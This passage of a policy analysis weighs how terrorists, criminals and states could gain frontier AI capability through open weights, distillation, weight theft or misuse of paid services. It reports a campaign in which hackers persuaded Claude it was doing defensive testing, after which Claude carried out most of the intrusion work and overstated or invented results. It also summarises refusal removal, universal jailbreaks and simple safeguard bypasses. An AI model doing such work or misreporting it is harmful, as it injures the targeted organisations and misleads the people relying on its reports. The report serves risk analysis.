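Covenant-72B is one of the largest models trained this way. About 20 participants, each running eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained the 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Clark 2026, *ImportAI 449*). Clark thinks people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024. The table compares its total computation, estimated at six FLOP per weight per token, with that of three centralized runs. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate.

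| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 (pretraining) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (rough estimate) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 80 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | about 1,000 |

The newer Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but it was trained on only 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Even running for a full year at 40% utilization, those chips would do less than half the computation used to train Covenant-72B. *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article on the cryptocurrency trade site TAO Daily, nevertheless calls Orion-100B the largest decentralized run ever announced.

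According to Epoch AI, the computation used in the largest decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. At 20-fold a year, decentralized runs would go from Covenant-72B's size to K3's in about 18 months. That seems optimistic, because the trend started from almost nothing and each further step requires far more hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough power for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly half of what K3 may have needed. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized runs to reach the frontier this decade.

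A covert actor would also find these networks hard to copy. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the right hardware, and every participant held the whole model. A secret project couldn't work that way, so the actor would need to control all the sites itself. It could divide 20,000 chips among eight sites, each drawing less than 4 megawatts, but the chips would do only as much work as about 13,000 in one place. The November 2026 rule also counts linked data centers together, although a seller who deals with one site may not know about the others.

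Dividing the chips among 2,500 sites, with eight at each, would make each site easy to hide. But it would mean renting, connecting and repairing 2,500 sites, and the model wouldn't fit if every site had to hold a full copy. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* explains that the site with the least memory then limits the size of the model. K3 is too large even to run on a standard server with eight B200s, and training takes several times as much memory as running. Other methods divide the model itself among the sites, but Epoch AI's main examples of these methods have only about eight billion weights.

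Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of the work is producing answers, which separate machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way on more than 800 machines. But it didn't have to pretrain the model, because it started from QwQ-32B, whose weights Alibaba had already published.

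## Cheaper routes to the same capability

Prime Intellect could skip pretraining because Alibaba had already paid for it and published the resulting model. A hostile actor can do the same. It can also avoid the cost of independent training by distilling another model, stealing weights or misusing a paid service.

| Route | Cost | Skill needed | What the actor gets | Likely users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
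| Adapting an open-weight model | Under $100 an hour to run the largest; up to millions of dollars for extra training | Little for a copy that someone else has altered; an experienced team for extra training | A private copy, some months behind the frontier, that nobody can monitor or withdraw | Anyone |
| Distillation | Perhaps a few million dollars for the answers, plus the training itself | A team that can already train models | A model of its own with some of the stronger model's skills | AI companies and states |
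| Theft of weights | From very little, with an insider's help, to $1 billion | Professional hackers or an insider | An exact copy of a frontier model | Major powers and some other states; criminals where defences are weak |
| Misuse of a paid service | A subscription or usage fees | Skill at deceiving the model and the company | A frontier model with filters, until the company notices | Criminals, state hackers and individuals |

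### What an attacker can add to an open-weight model

OpenAI ran the most thorough published test of the first route before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of $1 million to $10 million. This attacker could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

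That assumption is consistent with the earlier price calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same chips, utilization and rent as in the Kimi K2 example, the final run alone would cost about $11 million.

The researchers first cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general ability. Anyone who holds a model's weights can do the same. People have posted "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an unskilled actor can download one. Sellers of criminal AI tools have also built on existing models. The researchers then trained gpt-oss further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using puzzles from hacking competitions.

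The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April 2025. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organization, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's open-weight R1. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the best of the open models in biology, but mostly by small margins, and the researchers had not given the others the same extra training.

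The cybersecurity training barely improved gpt-oss. Every version scored below o3, and all the models, including o3, failed every task in simulated computer networks unless they had hints. Gpt-oss managed its time poorly, misused its tools and stopped too early, and more hacking practice didn't fix these problems.

OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model, so it had a stake in them. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that better data or tools might have made the model more capable. The study's age is a larger problem. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b has 140.8 points and o3 has 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 151.6. Anyone can now download a model with more general ability than o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison.

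Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, neither of which requires a large budget. If this holds for newer models, a poor group with a good open model would be close behind a rich group with the same model, and the quality of the best published weights would matter more than the attacker's money. A single study of one model is weak evidence for this, and an attacker with unusually good data might do better.

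### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the open-weight lag by finding a closed model that scores about the same as the best open one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or eight points on its index. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain eight points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a lag in months depends a good deal on when the leading models' scores jumped.

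Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have published their own measurements. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

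*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, covers only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

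| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Kimi K3 came out just after those July tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on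 none.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

That one success means a freely available model can sometimes break through a small, badly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders watching, though a real company might. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for the comparison, so an ordinary customer would have got less from those models than the scores suggest.

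K3 failed to achieve full exploits, but another open model soon succeeded. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai then released the weights. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders, so that they could repair software before attackers had anything similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that such models "have now arrived".

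On that benchmark, the head start lasted between four and five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap on a broader measure, Epoch AI's cyber index, where GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models. Counted back from August, that puts it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may well match Mythos Preview at one kind of exploit and trail it elsewhere. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress how dangerous open models have become, but Epoch AI's figure is also only a matter of months.

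Open models did even better in the most recent test. A Security, an Israeli company, had seven models look for planted flaws in web applications and published the results on 23 November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But the models worked inside A Security's own system, on one kind of target, and the company had already picked out the leads for them to follow, so the test doesn't show that open models have caught up at planning a whole attack.

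There is much less evidence for biology, which matters most for the worst cases. AISI warns that its figures don't cover other fields. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

When one developer withholds a model's weights, an actor that can run a downloaded model has recently had to wait about four to seven months for an open model of similar capability, in the areas researchers have measured. Under the cut-offs used here, that counts as a delay. It would become a real constraint only if open models stopped catching up or their developers stopped publishing them.

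### The price of running a very large model

According to TechInformed, Moonshot has published K3's weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify them, with special conditions mainly for large commercial services. The remaining obstacle is the hardware. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, but it uses different weights for different tokens, so the chips' memory has to hold all 2.8 trillion.

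At one byte per weight, that takes 2.8 terabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces it to 1.4 terabytes, usually with a small loss of quality. One Nvidia B200 chip has about 0.19 terabytes of memory, so a server with eight holds about 1.5 terabytes. Even the compressed model would leave almost no room on that server for the text it is working on. Two servers, with about 3 terabytes, would hold the compressed version comfortably, but the one-byte version would need three.

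At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, two servers cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. A full year costs about $560,000, less than a thousandth of the close follower's yearly budget. Buying them would cost about $1 million, assuming each server sells for $500,000. Three servers would cost 50% more. An actor willing to wait longer for each answer could keep the weights in the ordinary memory of a large server, without AI chips. The two servers' 16 chips are also far easier to obtain and hide than 20,000.

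Many actors would need less than this. Hosting companies run popular open models and charge by the token, although customers give up some privacy. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested against.

Real exploits cost more, but they are still cheap for organized crime. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

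An actor with few resources can run a smaller model on a single gaming computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, even a person who has a few thousand dollars and doesn't want to rent computing power is held back by about a year.

### Distillation

In distillation, the weaker model learns from the stronger model's answers. These can contain worked solutions to hard problems, which the weaker model would otherwise have to discover by trial and error in reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

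In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude without authorization, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours of their release.

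Anthropic has not said what the three companies paid. If an exchange averaged between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would have cost $0.5–2.4 million. That is small compared with the cost of a training run, but the exchanges don't replace one, because a model needs broad pretraining before another model's answers can refine it. Even at 10,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would contain only about 0.2% as many tokens as it used to pretrain Kimi K2.

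An actor can avoid that expense by starting from an open-weight model. It still needs a team that can train models, thousands of accounts that look genuine, and questions that cover the skills it wants. Most terrorist groups would have no reason to do this, because they can wait for someone else to publish the result. All three companies that Anthropic named have released open-weight models. If distillation helped these companies, everyone who downloads their models also got more capable ones sooner.

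Distillation passes on only the abilities that appear in the teacher model's outputs. A White House official has accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from an American model, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason why K3 did so much worse on cyber exploits than its general ability would suggest. That would make sense if the teacher refused to write exploits. This explanation remains a guess, and GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer can close much of this gap within weeks, whatever the method.

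### Stealing the weights

Stealing a frontier model's weights gives an attacker the complete model without training one. The difficulty of the theft depends on the developer's defences. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, sorts potential attackers into five levels by the effort they could put into one operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
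|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skilled amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking unit on a routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

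Each attacker level has a matching security level at which a developer could probably stop an attack of that strength. Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching the fifth security level would take years and probably require help from national-security agencies.

Matching the five classes of actor to these levels is a matter of judgement. A typical terrorist group would be at level 1 or 2, and a rich criminal organization at level 3. Some mid-sized states have hacking units good enough for level 4, even if they could never train a frontier model. Only the United States, China and perhaps a few others could mount a level 5 operation. A private firm could hire people with level 3 skills but would risk prosecution and the loss of its business.

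This ranking doesn't hold when insiders are involved, because an employee who already has access may not need much money or help. A terrorist group that persuaded or threatened the right engineer could do far more than its budget would otherwise allow. It would still have to find that person and get past any internal checks the company has.

The size of the files helps the defender a little. Copying 2.8 terabytes takes about six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A thief who used only a hundredth of that speed to stay unnoticed would need 26 days. A developer can therefore make theft harder by limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights.

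Withholding weights holds back only the actors who can't steal them. A company whose security only reaches level 2 would keep its model from most terrorist groups, but not from a determined crime syndicate, and it would barely hinder a major power. A stolen model also becomes outdated as quickly as any other, so a state that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep stealing newer versions.

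### Misusing a paid service

The last route is to misuse a model while it stays on its developer's servers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the hackers convinced Claude it was helping with defensive security tests. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers' other tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. Claude overstated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work.

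The hackers' own state has strong AI companies, yet they chose an American service, which suggests that this route can appeal even to actors with alternatives. It costs little, requires no hardware and gives access to the newest models. But the group used it before open models could do comparable work, so a similar group might now choose an open model instead.

The developer can defend a model on its own servers in ways that are impossible with a downloaded copy. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the traffic ran through its servers. According to The Next Web, SaferAI could not finish its cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Some closed models are less well protected. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that bypass a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company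 can fix such weaknesses for all its customers at once.

Fasano and colleagues compared the two kinds of protection directly. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests and never worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and a patient attacker might find tricks its researchers didn't try.

Access to a paid service can also end without warning for reasons unrelated to the customer. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign from American users, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. An attacker relying on either model for a long operation would have lost its main tool that day, while one running a downloaded model could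 have continued.

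## How long a shortfall of money holds an actor back

An actor that can't afford to train a model today has to wait until the price falls to its budget, unless a cheaper route is open. How long it waits depends on the size of the shortfall and how fast the price falls, and researchers disagree widely about how fast that will be.

### Why capabilities appear at the top and then spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling price of training to newer chips, which do more operations per dollar, and better training methods, which need fewer operations. Training a program to classify ImageNet images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year.

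Cheaper training lets more actors reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets each actor get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The performance effect helps the biggest spenders too, so they keep moving ahead while other actors reach their earlier level.

In one example, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some "Capability X". As training gets cheaper, the investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the investor has capabilities that the other two lack. A dangerous capability would spread in the same order, first to a few large developers that a government could supervise and later to many small ones that it could not.

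Something like this happened after GPT-3. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 used. Part of that increase came from bigger budgets rather than the access effect.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods and that nobody uses anyone else's model. Pilz and colleagues point out that all three assumptions are false. The leaders have raised their spending fastest and keep many of their methods secret, which leaves poorer actors further behind than the example suggests. But some developers publish their weights, which can let poorer actors close the gap in a day.

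### Turning the shortfall into years

Let C be the cost of training a given model today, B the actor's budget, and r the factor by which the fixed-capability cost falls each year. After t years, the model costs C divided by r^t. The actor can afford it once that equals B, which gives

waiting time = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model costs $500 million, a round number within the close follower's range, and the actor has $5 million. The price has to fall a hundredfold. If it falls threefold a year, that takes 4.2 years. If it falls tenfold a year, it takes two.

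A related formula gives the age of the newest frontier model that the actor could reproduce now. Let C be the cost of today's frontier model and g the factor by which frontier spending grows each year. An older frontier model was cheaper to begin with, and its price has fallen since. One that is a years old now costs C divided by (g × r)^a, so

age = ln(C/B) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(r))

If r is 3 and g is 2.4, the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found for frontier runs, an actor with $5 million could match the frontier of 2.3 years ago. It would need 4.2 years to match today's frontier. If its budget never grew, it would fall about five months further behind every year.

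Both answers depend on the logarithm of the shortfall, so mistakes about money change them relatively little, and most of the uncertainty comes from r. If the model costs $1 billion, the wait grows by less than eight months when r is 3 and by less than four when r is 10. If the actor instead had to match the leader's budget of $25 billion, the shortfall would be fifty times larger, but the wait would be 7.8 years when r is 3 and 3.7 years when r is 10.

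### How fast the price falls

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text, and fitted an equation in which performance depends on model size, the amount of training data and the year. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold fall each year.

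That interval now looks too narrow. A later calculation with updated data put the yearly factor anywhere between 1.5 and 64. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, has since called clearly false. The equation covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the gains from teaching models to reason.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) includes newer models by combining 38 tests into one scale of capability. To estimate how much extra computation improves capability when methods stay the same, it uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. It attributes any improvement that extra computation can't explain to better methods and data. Its central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold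 each year, but the three generations gave factors from 1 to 50. The estimate depends on twelve models from one company, which is weak evidence for such an important number.

The fastest estimate comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the computation needed to match an existing level of AI performance falls. For each level on an index of test scores, the author tracked how the least computation any model had used to reach it changed between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

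A hostile latecomer's progress would resemble this more than it would resemble progress at the frontier. Two Alibaba models fit the fast estimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the computation.

But the method gives unstable results, with a yearly factor of about 2 at one level of capability and about 30,000 at another. In the discussion beneath *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic attributed the high estimate to two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The critic withdrew that objection after removing them lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. Other objections remain, namely that newer developers may train their models to do well on popular tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they do more computation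 with each answer. Still, the critic agreed that a yearly factor of 3 was too low for catch-up progress, and the critic's forecast for the following year, about 13-fold, was fairly close to the author's 20-fold.

Ho's own best guess, published in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He described the evidence behind all such estimates as shoddy.

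*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives a lower number, based on 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It separates improvements shared across the industry from those that belong to a single company. Between the first and last parts of the data, about 20 months apart, shared progress cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5 per year.

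The table applies each estimate to the hundredfold shortfall. It assumes that the price of computation itself stays the same.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Range | Wait | Wait across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 years | 1.1 to 11 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | – | 3.7 years | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.6 years | 1.2 years to never |
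| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.0 years | 1.2 to 6.6 years |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 1.5 years | 0.9 to 6.6 years |

Cheaper chips should shorten these waits. Cottier and colleagues assume that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year. If the computation needed also fell threefold a year, the cost would fall 4.2-fold a year, and the 4.2-year wait would shorten to 3.2 years. But an actor that rents chips can't count on this while rental prices are rising.

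Much steeper price falls, of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, are also cited in this debate, but they are for using a model of a given ability, not training one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that they reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run, as well as better methods. On one difficult science test, better methods account for a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Putting 900 into the waiting-time formula would wrongly shorten the wait to eight months.

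### Why a newcomer may wait longer

These estimates describe the industry as a whole or its most efficient developers, and a newcomer may be less efficient than either. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. If r is 3, needing 2.3 times the computation adds nine months to the wait, and needing 60 times as much adds 3.7 years. Microsoft is an extreme case, but even within the same large company, the top tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the bottom tenth, after allowing for release dates. A small team that copies a recipe could therefore fall far short of its target even when its budget looks sufficient.

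Better methods may also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about a sixth of the computation the older design did in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and about a twenty-sixth in runs thirty times larger. The paper attributes most of the algorithmic progress up to 2023 to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. A developer that trained only small models would have gained much less from both.

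*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme version, in which new methods help only developers whose computation keeps growing too. An actor with a fixed amount of computation would then reach a limit that better methods could never get it past. The Qwen comparison is evidence against such a strict limit, at least over short periods. The experiments with the two designs were also too small to be a good guide to the actor in the example. At the chip speed and rent used for Kimi K2, $5 million buys about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a million times more than the largest of those runs used.

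Distillation may matter more. Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data produced by stronger models. In one early case, distillation preserved 97% of a model's ability with 3% of the original training computation. Such savings require someone else to train the stronger model and let others use it. If developers withheld their weights and also stopped people from harvesting the outputs of their online services, r would probably fall for everyone outside those companies. It is unclear by how much, because Ho and colleagues still found a rapid fall after leaving out the models they knew to be distilled in 2025.

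### Training compared with waiting for a release

A poorly funded actor can get a model much sooner by waiting for somebody else to release weights than by waiting until it can afford to train its own. The open-weight lag has recently been only about four to seven months, while an actor with a hundredfold shortfall would have to wait two years to train independently if r is 10, and more than 13 months even if r is 60. It would then still have to spend its whole budget and carry out the project, whereas downloading weights is free.

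The formula also gives the budget an actor needs for training to be faster than waiting for an open release. Suppose an open equivalent of the $500 million model will appear in six months. To afford its own version by then, an actor needs about $290 million today if r is 3, $160 million if r is 10, or $65 million if r is 60. In practice it would need more, because the project takes time. For an actor with less money, training makes sense only if it expects the open release not to happen or wants something that no released model offers.

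If every developer withheld its weights and the actor had no other shortcut, the time it needed to train its own model would determine whether it faced a delay or a real constraint. The dividing line is two years, which is exactly how long an actor with a hundredfold shortfall would wait if prices fell tenfold a year (r = 10). If assembling the team and training the model added a year, r would have to be above 100 for the actor to finish within two years. A patient actor could do some of the preparation while prices fell, so these steps might add less than a year.

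In a rough check against the companies that release open models, the formulas fit poorly. The close follower's budget is about a thirty-fifth of the leader's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a similarly large gap, with Anthropic spending more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With a thirty-fifth of the budget, a follower should be 22 months behind the frontier if r is 3 and 13 months behind if r is 10. The actual lag is much shorter. Even for a lag of seven months, the formula would need an r of about 185.

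So something besides money must affect how long these companies take to catch up. They have experienced teams and the usual advantages of a follower, and the leaders spend part of their budgets on products and research that a follower can skip. The formulas therefore probably overstate the wait for a capable company that works in the open. A terrorist group has few of these advantages, so this correction doesn't apply to it.

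### Chips, staff and the meaning of "capability"

Both formulas assume that an actor with enough money can get chips and staff. Chips become less of an obstacle over time. If the computation needed for training fell a hundredfold, a run that takes 20,000 chips would take 200 of the same kind, drawing about 0.3 megawatts. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers could then train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. It adds that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train such a model.

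Salaries don't fall in the same way. Fifteen people paid $330,000 each would use up nearly all of the $5 million in a year. The formula assumes the entire cost falls by the factor r, so it is most reliable for the part spent on chips. It also assumes a constant budget. If the budget doubled every year, the 4.2-year wait would shrink to 2.6 years.

A single capability score leaves out differences between skills that may matter to an attacker. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. Someone who wants help with hacking cares about the price of a model with that skill, which may fall faster or more slowly than the average across skills.

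Some dangerous skills may not require a general-purpose model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. At the Kimi K2 rates, that much computation costs a little over $200. Building such a model still takes scientific data, experiments and people who understand them, but the price of computation would hold almost nobody back.

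## Terrorist groups

Burtell and Woodside suggested that some well-funded terrorist groups might be able to train a large model, which was reasonable for GPT-3. Matching Kimi K3, however, costs about $700 million a year, or $200 million at the low end of the range. Very few terrorist groups have ever handled that much money, and those that did also had to pay for wars, salaries and sometimes the running of whole cities.

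### Income, and what is left of it

Islamic State, which seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was probably the richest of the terrorist groups. Researchers at King's College London and the accounting firm EY estimated in 2017 that it took in $970 million to $1.9 billion in 2014. About half of that came from looting, confiscations and fines, including cash from banks in captured cities, which the group could take only once. By 2016 its income had fallen to $520–870 million.

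Islamic State was also governing several million people. The researcher Aymenn Jawad Al-Tamimi published a month of accounts from its province of Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, where nearly two-thirds of the spending went on fighters' pay and military bases. Most of the rest paid for public services, police and aid. The group lost most of its tax and oil income when it lost its territory. By early 2024, UN member states estimated that its leadership had only $10–25 million in reserve.

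Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and militia, now has the most money. The US Treasury said in 2018 that Iran gave it about $700 million a year, and in November 2025 that Iran had sent it more than $1 billion since January. The Treasury published these figures while making a case for sanctions, so they may be too high. Hezbollah also has to pay for fighters, pensions, schools, hospitals and recovery from its 2024 war with Israel.

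Hamas had a foreign investment portfolio worth more than $500 million in 2022, according to the Treasury. The State Department put Iran's support for Hamas and other Palestinian groups at up to $100 million a year. Hamas also taxed Gaza, but it had to run a government there, and it has been fighting for survival since October 2023.

Al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the commission that investigated them. Its richest affiliate today is al-Shabaab in Somalia, which the US Treasury says raises more than $100 million a year.

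Nobody knows how much of its income such a group could divert to one uncertain research project. The table uses an assumed share of one tenth, which seems high for an organization at war.

| Group | Yearly money | A tenth of it | Share of the close follower's $700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2014 | $970 million to $1.9 billion | $97–190 million | 14–27% |
| Islamic State, 2016 | $520–870 million | $52–87 million | 7–12% |
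| Hezbollah, 2025 (from Iran) | Over $1 billion | About $100 million | 14% |
| Al-Shabaab | Over $100 million | About $10 million | 1.4% |
| Al-Qaeda before 2001 | About $30 million | About $3 million | 0.4% |

With the possible exception of Islamic State in 2014, no terrorist group reaches even $200 million, the bottom of the follower's range. Islamic State could have had up to $380 million if it had diverted a fifth of its income, but only for a year or two.

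The shortfall also shrinks as training gets cheaper. If the price of matching K3 fell tenfold a year, Hezbollah's $100 million would be enough after ten months, and al-Shabaab's $10 million after 22. If it fell threefold a year, Hezbollah would wait 21 months and al-Shabaab almost four years. So a lack of money alone might not hold back the richest group for the two years that count as a real constraint. The best evidence on whether such a group could carry out the project comes from earlier attempts at secret science.

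### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran the most ambitious chemical and biological weapons programme of any terrorist group on record. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed its history in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) from interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row.

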